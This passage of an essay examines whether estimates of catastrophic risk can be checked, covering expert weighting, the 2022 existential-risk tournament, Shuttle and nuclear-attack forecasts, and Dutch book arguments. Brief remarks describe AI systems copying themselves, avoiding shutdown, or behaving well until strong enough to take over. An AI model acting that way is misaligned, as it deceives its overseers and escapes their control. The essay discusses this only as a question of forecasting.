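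An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, meaning how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a flat spread over the plausible values. Suppose Ben's ranges are about a third as wide as Anna's, and the information scores are 2.0 for him and 1.0 for her. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score, which gives 0.83 for Anna and 0.20 for Ben, so Anna gets about 80% of the weight and Ben 20%.

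On the question that matters, Anna's answers imply a 10% chance that a river will overtop a dyke, and Ben's imply 1%. The weighted estimate is 8.2%, whereas equal weights would give 5.5%. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. They choose the minimum that makes the combined forecast most accurate on the seed questions. If that minimum were above 0.10, Ben would get no weight and the estimate would be Anna's 10%.

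In practice, calibration mostly determines the experts' weights because they differ so much in it. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Within a study, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Fewer than a third of these professionals qualified as statistically accurate, even though the questions were about their own fields, according to *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018).

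On the seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, since the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights. The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies in this test. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 1 in 1,000.

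The methods were scored on calibration multiplied by informativeness. On the held-back questions, performance weights had only about three-quarters of the calibration score of equal weights, but they scored higher overall because their answers were about twice as informative. An engineer choosing a dyke's height may want the narrower range that performance weights give. Someone whose main fear is a surprise outside the range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

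Earlier tests had mixed results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but not when they extended the work to 40. Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his model. He invented the model and has a stake in it, but the data are open to other researchers.

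A common shortcut for combining experts' estimates is to average their low, middle and high values separately. The resulting ranges are usually too narrow, and in 18 of the 33 studies they failed a standard test of statistical accuracy.

### The 2022 forecasts three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had known answers, covering AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

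Superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

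Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas. One predicted no change, and the other continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. That doesn't make them useful for forecasting catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no change can be right in most years and still miss every catastrophe.

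Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than expertise did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The largest misses concerned AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

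| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single surprise at 2.3% proves little, since a well-calibrated forecaster will have some, but four in a row are harder to excuse. The four were not independent, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022, so it may be fairer to count them as one large mistake. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. By 2026 the superforecasters expected faster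 progress on software tasks than the experts did.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Experts in both fields expected more change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

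The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. They found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. With so few questions and such small differences in accuracy, the comparison could have missed a weak link. But so far, neither the participants who expected catastrophe nor those who didn't have a better short-run record that would justify trusting their forecasts for 2100 more.

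The AI results weaken one argument for a low risk of extinction, which is that AI will progress slowly. The olympiad result shouldn't change the estimate of a superforecaster who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control of the systems. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, will by then have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

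### The Space Shuttle

Few estimates of catastrophic risk can be checked against a record, but NASA launched the Space Shuttle often enough to test some very different ones. Its managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of Challenger in January 1986. He pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The managers' figure is not entirely certain, because a later NASA official recalled it as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

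NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. Two accidents are enough to reject the managers' figure but too few to estimate the true rate precisely, especially as NASA changed the shuttle over the years.

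The managers could have based their estimate on how often similar rockets had failed. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that boosted the shuttle, and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people. They wrote that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman questioned whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

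Officials also misread their own near misses. The rubber seals in the booster joints were not designed to erode at all, but hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a seal in a test had failed only when it was cut to the full radius. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

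Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That run was practically certain if the managers' estimate was right and had a 79% chance if the engineers' was, so it was only weak evidence about which group was right. The loss on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence, because it was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' estimate than on the managers'.

The engineers may also have been too optimistic. In 2011 NASA used what it had learned over 30 years to recalculate the risk of the early flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites a report in the newspaper Florida Today that the study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. The estimate for a flight in 2011 was 1 in 90. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, reports that the risk hardly fell over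 the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its causes.

This later estimate is also open to some doubt. If the risks were that high, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, so either it was lucky or its model overstated the early danger.

Formal risk models have been too pessimistic before. During the Apollo programme, NASA hired General Electric to calculate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and the company put it below 5%. The experience strengthened NASA's preference for careful design over numerical risk estimates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. Six of the seven Apollo crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. The estimate may have been fair for the early designs, which engineers then improved, but it was far too low as a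 forecast of the programme.

### A decade without a nuclear attack

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who had helped create the main US programme for securing former Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the results. Seventy-nine of the experts estimated the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. Their median estimate was 20% and the mean was 29.2%. Four answers of 100% account for about five percentage points of the mean.

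The experts thought other kinds of attack were at least about as likely over the same period. Their mean estimates were 32.6% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 30.5% for a major chemical attack and 39.8% for a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material over much of a city. Lugar suggested that the chance of at least one of the four kinds of attack could be as high as 70%.

He warned that he had not run a scientific poll. Booker, Baxter and Scouras report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) that most people who cited the survey over the next two decades omitted this warning. Their literature appendix (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects examples. Edieal Pinker's 2005 paper on terror warnings presents the survey's 29.2% figure as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal was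 more sceptical, arguing that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating the risk because it makes their expertise more valuable.

Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks had happened by 2024. The 2013 sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, but the question was about terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army.

The survey's median five-year estimate was 10% for a nuclear attack and no higher than 25% for any other kind of attack it covered. The median expert therefore thought that each kind would probably not happen, so the absence of any one kind would not show that the experts were wrong. Arms Control Wonk (2009) nonetheless remarked that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the five-year estimates to hold up.

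The outcome of the ten-year forecast is also weak evidence against it. An expert who gave a nuclear attack a 20% chance, the survey's median, gave an 80% chance to the actual outcome of no attack. If another expert had said 1%, the decade without an attack would favor that estimate by a likelihood ratio of 99 to 80, or about 1.24. Someone who found the two estimates equally credible in 2005 should by 2015 have given the lower one a 55% chance of being right, or 58% if the higher estimate were the survey's mean of 29.2%. If the true chance were 20% a decade, it would take 14 decades in a row without an attack before the probability of such a run fell below 5%.

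All 79 answers were about the same decade, so there is only one outcome to check them against. That outcome refutes the four people who answered 100%, if they meant it literally, and counts noticeably against anyone who said 90%. It doesn't prove that the one person who answered zero was right, and it doesn't explain why nothing happened. The experts may have overestimated the danger, the programmes to secure nuclear material may have worked, or the world may have been lucky.

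Taking the four kinds of attack together gives a somewhat stronger test. If the chance of at least one was 70%, the chance of none was 30%. A rival who gave each kind a 1% chance and treated them as independent would have put the chance of none at 96%, which is 3.2 times as high. Seeing none would therefore move someone from even odds between the two forecasts to 76% in favour of the rival.

The survey also contained a question that was easier to score, because its answer was a count, which can show how far a forecast missed and in which direction. Lugar asked how many new countries would get nuclear weapons, and the median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and no other new country had acquired nuclear weapons by 2025. At five years most experts were about right, since 65 of 83 had said one or two. At ten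 years only 8 of 77 had said fewer than two, and at twenty years only 3 of 63 had. The experts expected too much proliferation, and their error grew the further ahead they forecast. That fits Bialik's suspicion better than the absence of a nuclear attack does, although an honest expert who gave too much weight to the spread of nuclear technology would have made the same mistake.

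## Can an estimate of a rare catastrophe be checked?

A decade without a nuclear attack was weak evidence against an estimate of 20%. A decade without a catastrophe would be almost useless for deciding whether its risk is 1% or one in a million, because that outcome is nearly certain either way. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters' records on other rare events would have to be impossibly long to show which forecasters to believe.

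Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

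### How many forecasts it takes

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Call G's floor $\varepsilon$, which is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability $p$ below the floor, and on such an event F's expected advantage is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\;\approx\;\varepsilon-p+p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}.$$

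This averages $\varepsilon/4$, or 0.0025, over all values of $p$ from 0 to $\varepsilon$. Only one event in a hundred falls in that range, so F's average advantage over all events is $\varepsilon^2/4$, or 0.000025. Luck gives a single score a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 20,000 times that average advantage.

If F and G forecast different events, the luck in both records counts. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, the expected gap must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their averages. This requires

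$$N=\frac{1.645^2\times 2\times 0.25}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2}\approx 2\times10^{9}$$

forecasts each. Narayanan and Kapoor got a hundred million because they worked in orders of magnitude and dropped the constants, so on their own assumptions the problem is about twenty times worse than they state.

But the two forecasters don't need to answer different questions, and in a tournament they normally wouldn't. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99% of them and the luck cancels out. The variance of the remaining difference is about $\varepsilon^2/4$, the same as F's average advantage, so

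$$N=\frac{1.645^2\times \varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2}=\frac{1.645^2\times 4}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 110{,}000.$$

An organiser could also leave out the ordinary questions and use only questions with true probabilities below 1%. The advantage and the variance per question are then both $\varepsilon/4$, and the number of questions needed falls to about 1,100. The formula assumes that the total follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true when about five of the events happen. Without that assumption, the organiser would need about 140,000 questions if they are mixed and 1,400 if they are all rare. The Brier score does about as well as the logarithmic score on the same questions.

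A simpler case shows why about a thousand questions are enough. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none happens. If her estimates were right, the chance of that would be only 5%.

Such a test needs more questions the lower a forecaster's floor is. Detecting someone who never gives a probability below one in 10,000 would take about 140,000 questions, all with true probabilities below that. The events also have to be largely independent, since a thousand questions that all depend on whether one war breaks out are closer to a single question. Organisers don't know the true probabilities, so they would have to draw the questions from areas with good records, such as dam failures, bank collapses and extreme weather.

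The harder obstacle is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not transfer to extinction by AI. Someone can forecast dam failures well by looking up how often dams fail and adjusting for the dam's age, but there is no comparable record for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what we should think if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Her record would persuade few people. A good score on questions about rare events would show that a forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, which is useful, but not that she understands how advanced AI will behave.

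So far, the 2022 tournament has shown no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to repeat the comparison with questions whose outcomes will be known in 2030.

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

Survey evidence suggests that many people cannot tell 1% from 0.01% when they answer such questions. Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the organisers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, according to the tournament report,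 as quoted by titotal. The new median for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times lower than the original.

The organisers switched from percentages to odds and gave examples of very rare events at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. People mostly see percentages in forecasts of elections or rain, where the answer lies between 5% and 95%, and anything below 1% is awkward to write. They see odds of one in a million in lotteries. The examples also suggest how small a probability has to be to count as unlikely. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which change mattered more, and one proposed testing this by giving some people percentages with examples of very rare events, and others odds with everyday examples such as a coin toss.

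Neither answer looks like a considered belief. Both answers came from people in the same sample, and the two medians are so far apart that at least one must be wrong by a factor of more than 800. As titotal notes, both could be wrong by that much. There is no obvious reason to trust the low median more than the high one.

The organisers did not run this test on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be very large. If using odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of only a hundred, their median for extinction by AI would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

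The wording of a question affects experts' estimates too. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI researchers gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability or for its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the wording changed the answers to every forecasting question in the survey. Some questionnaires also make it impossible to give a very small estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the lowest option at the Harvard event described earlier was "Under 5%", so a person who thought the risk was one in a million ticked the same box as one who thought it was 4%.

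### Errors that forecasters share

Averaging estimates reduces the mistakes that differ between people, but not the ones they share. Narayanan and Kapoor think the shared mistakes mostly make estimates of AI risk too high. Many people go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. People who think the technology is enormously powerful will naturally tend to think it could also do great harm. This selection is presumably stronger in AI safety, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible.

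It may affect forecasters too. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction. According to a passage from the tournament report, quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, about 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament and 9% of the superforecasters had attended one of the movement's meetups. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

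Self-selection into a field does not prove that anyone in it is wrong. Seismologists presumably choose their field because they think earthquakes matter, but if they exaggerated the risk, others could soon show it from earthquake records. Estimates of extinction by AI can't be corrected this way, so any bias people bring into the field can last.

Signalling may also raise estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Signalling could lower estimates among people who pride themselves on their scepticism, though they often decline to give a number.

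Anchoring on published figures can push estimates up or down. If a well-known researcher guesses that a new danger has a 5% chance of ending humanity, later researchers may start from 5% and adjust only a little. 5% then looks like the moderate position, though titotal points out that 0.1% might have looked moderate if it had been the first guess. The medians from the 2022 tournament are now well known, so future forecasts may cluster around them, which would look like growing agreement even if nobody had learned anything.

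People may also treat their ignorance as a reason to give a middling probability. titotal imagines asking a man called Ed how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. This error leads people to overestimate very unlikely events, but it would lead them to underestimate a catastrophe that was nearly certain.

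Normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present, lowers estimates. It leads people to ignore warnings of floods and hurricanes. People may also avoid information that would frighten them. Breaking a disaster into steps can also make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain, as Carlsmith acknowledges in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of passing each of six stages.

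Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That may be fair in an argument about policy, but anyone who wants to know the probability has to consider errors in both directions, and nobody has measured how large they are. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that general outlook influences the estimates. A common reason, such as a belief that governments handle emergencies badly, may explain this pattern, but expertise in AI would not.

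### What divides the worried from the sceptical

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out what these outlooks consist of. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were experts worried about AI, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by other effective altruists. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

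The median worried participant initially estimated a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended at 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the worried group's own summary began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and one reader noticed that the sceptics' version left this out.

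Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI systems would less often develop goals that might lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better.

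These expectations came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often wiped out others when it arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought had a poor record in forecasting. One commenter suggested that the worried side has little choice but to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it.

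The gap almost closed in forecasts for the next thousand years. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But Rosenberg and colleagues both extended the deadline and widened the definition of harm, so it is hard to say how much each change narrowed the gap.

This disagreement will be hard to settle soon. One of the best questions for resolving it was whether an evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the sceptics and the worried participants by only about 1.2 points. That figure is an average over possible answers, so a striking discovery could narrow the gap more.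 The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would change their views, whereas the worried participants were more interested in progress on alignment, so even good evidence for one group might not persuade the other.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Some probabilities are so small that a mistake in the reasoning is a bigger worry than the danger itself. In the late 1990s, critics feared that a new particle accelerator on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into strange matter too. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years. If those collisions produced dangerous clumps, some would have ended up in stars and destroyed them. The physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of disaster was below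 2 in a billion per year of operation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Write $f$ for the chance that the argument is flawed, $a$ for the risk of disaster if it is sound and $b$ for the risk if it is flawed. The probability that matters is

$$\text{overall risk}=(1-f)\,a+f\,b.$$

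The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The second term is then 0.003 × 0.001, or 3 in a million, which is 1,500 times the physicists' figure. It would be smaller than their figure only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were below about 1 in 1.5 million.

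Serious errors are not rare in scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8 because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the explosion killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

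The collider argument also had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this using the rate at which planets form, and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, which is a reason to think that $b$ is small.

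The main dispute is over how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, and no experiment can measure that probability. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the total probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist might reply that most imaginable errors in a safety paper would have nothing to do with whether the Earth survives. Either way, the chance of disaster given a flaw is a subjective probability, even though the original risk figure came from physics.

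A 2008 analysis of LHC safety by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano reduced the problem by giving several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they don't, well-established physics suggests that they would keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped some made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If both of those claims are wrong, dense stars would have captured such black holes long ago, and those stars are still there. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of failing would all fail only once in a million cases, though arguments by the same people using related theories are never fully independent. No set of human arguments is reliable enough to support probabilities below $10^{-40}$, which Mangano mentioned in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain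 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

Model error matters much less for the larger probabilities in the AI debate. If someone estimates the risk at 10%, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw hardly changes it. Allowing for such flaws raises extremely low estimates and lowers extremely high ones. Suppose a researcher's argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and that the risk would then be 5%. Her overall estimate should be about 90%.

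Ed's mistake about Yellowstone was different. He treated the chance that the geologists are wrong as if it were the chance of an eruption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are badly wrong and that, if they are, the chance of an eruption is 1 in 100. That adds 1 in 10,000 to their estimate, bringing it to about 1 in 5,900. The risk more than doubles but is still far below 5%.

### Predicting other forecasters

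When nobody can wait for the outcome, organisers can at least check how well forecasters predict one another's estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend doing this with reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-run questions. In their version, organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median estimate. The teams learn within days how well they did. The method depends on the teams being unable to collude, having no easier way to predict each other's answers than estimating the truth, and being able to get closer to the truth by working harder.

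Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these conditions hold for AI. Working harder helps forecasters only if there is evidence to find, and they can now more easily take their cue from the last tournament's published medians. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but forecasters had data on those questions.

In the tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' views put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the best fifth said 1.1% and the worst 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes this as a sign that people who best understand the opposing arguments tend to give lower estimates. But most people assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate is near the median will predict the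 median well even without understanding the arguments. Participants had to predict the answers of both groups, whose medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so assuming that others agreed with them would have helped people with low estimates more than those who said 32%.

Consistency checks are more modest but harder to dispute. Karger and colleagues warn that people sometimes give a war in the next three years a lower probability than their estimates for the individual years allow. At least one of those estimates must be wrong, whether or not a war occurs. Passing the check proves little, since a forecaster's estimates can be consistent and still all be far too high.

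### Checking against smaller harms

Ord and colleagues suggest another test. If a theory of a catastrophe also predicts how often smaller disasters of the same kind will happen, researchers can compare those predictions with the record. This works well for asteroids because small ones arrive often. It works less well for terrorism, even though titotal cites more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years whose death tolls follow a fairly regular pattern. Extending that pattern to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude of death toll, and the extension covers another seven. A slight downward curve that nobody could see in the data would make the answer a thousand times smaller.

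Weather forecasters have a similar problem with extreme rain, though they have far more data. A forecast that gives a probability for every possible amount of rain can be right about ordinary days and wrong about the heaviest rain. Such rain is so rare that these errors barely change the forecast's average score. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, note that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the correct forecast from one that is wrong about the extremes. They propose choosing a high threshold and checking whether rain exceeds it as often as the forecasts imply and, when it does, by as much. A forecast can fail these checks even if it is well calibrated in the ordinary sense. It is tail-calibrated if it passes both more and more closely as the threshold rises.

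The same checks could apply to forecasts of smaller harms from AI, such as the number of cyberattacks that do more than a given amount of damage. They would need many such events, and they could not test forecasts about thresholds that no event has crossed. They may still help test new sources of estimates, such as language models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes experiments in which language models estimated cybersecurity risks. The estimates were consistent with one another and moved in plausible directions, but nobody had yet shown that the numbers were accurate.

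Such checks have to include forecasts of harms that never happened. People tend to look for someone who foresaw a disaster only after it has struck, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that this rewards exaggeration. Someone who predicts a financial crisis every year attracts little notice until one happens, and then becomes famous. Tichy proposes an ordinary calibration check, which groups forecasts by the prediction made rather than by outcome.

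Smaller harms are informative about extinction only if the two have the same cause. If AI systems resist control more often as they become more capable, the number of minor incidents should grow, and a long quiet period would be evidence against this theory. If a capable system would instead behave well until it was strong enough to take over, there should be no incidents before the catastrophe, and a quiet record would be evidence neither for nor against the theory.

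## Why put a number on such a risk at all?

Some people who accept that nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk still think it is worth making one. Their oldest argument is about consistency. Ramsey remarked in his 1926 essay that if someone's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a clever bookmaker can take money from them whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees this loss a Dutch book.

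The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who is 51% sure that a statement is true and also 51% sure that it is false. She should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.02 and is certain to get back $1.

Other mistakes of this kind are easier to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a laboratory leak will start a pandemic by 2035, and a week later gives a 5% chance of a pandemic from any cause by that date. At those odds, she would pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if a leak starts a pandemic. She would also accept $5 for promising to pay $100 if there is a pandemic from any cause.

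| What happens by 2035 | She collects | She pays out | Net result, counting the $10 and the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pandemic | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| A pandemic with another cause | $0 | $100 | −$105 |
| A pandemic from a laboratory leak | $100 | $100 | −$5 |

She loses in every case. The 2022 AI Impacts medians were also higher for the narrower catastrophe than for the broader one, though different people answered the two questions.

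Betting odds that break the rules of probability always allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that odds that obey the rules never do, at least with a finite number of bets. But the forecaster loses money only if she places the bets, and she can refuse. The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would guarantee her a profit. He answers that a person with consistent beliefs would accept a guaranteed profit too, so inconsistency gains her nothing. The threat of losing money matters less than the mistake it exposes, which is that the forecaster has priced a risk above a larger risk that includes it.

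Consistency doesn't determine which figure she should change. She could lower the first to 3% or raise the second to 15%. Consistent beliefs can also be badly wrong. The two reviewers of Carlsmith's report with the most extreme estimates could both have been perfectly consistent.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage made a more general argument, which starts from choices between actions instead of bets. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) proposed several axioms for consistent preferences. One is that a person can rank any two actions and that her rankings never run in a circle. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if she would choose the same action whichever way an election went, she should choose it before she knows the result.

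Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all his axioms acts as if she had one probability for each event and a scale for how much she wants each outcome. She always prefers the action with the highest expected utility, which is expected value measured on that scale. She need not have any numbers in mind, because the theorem derives them from her choices.

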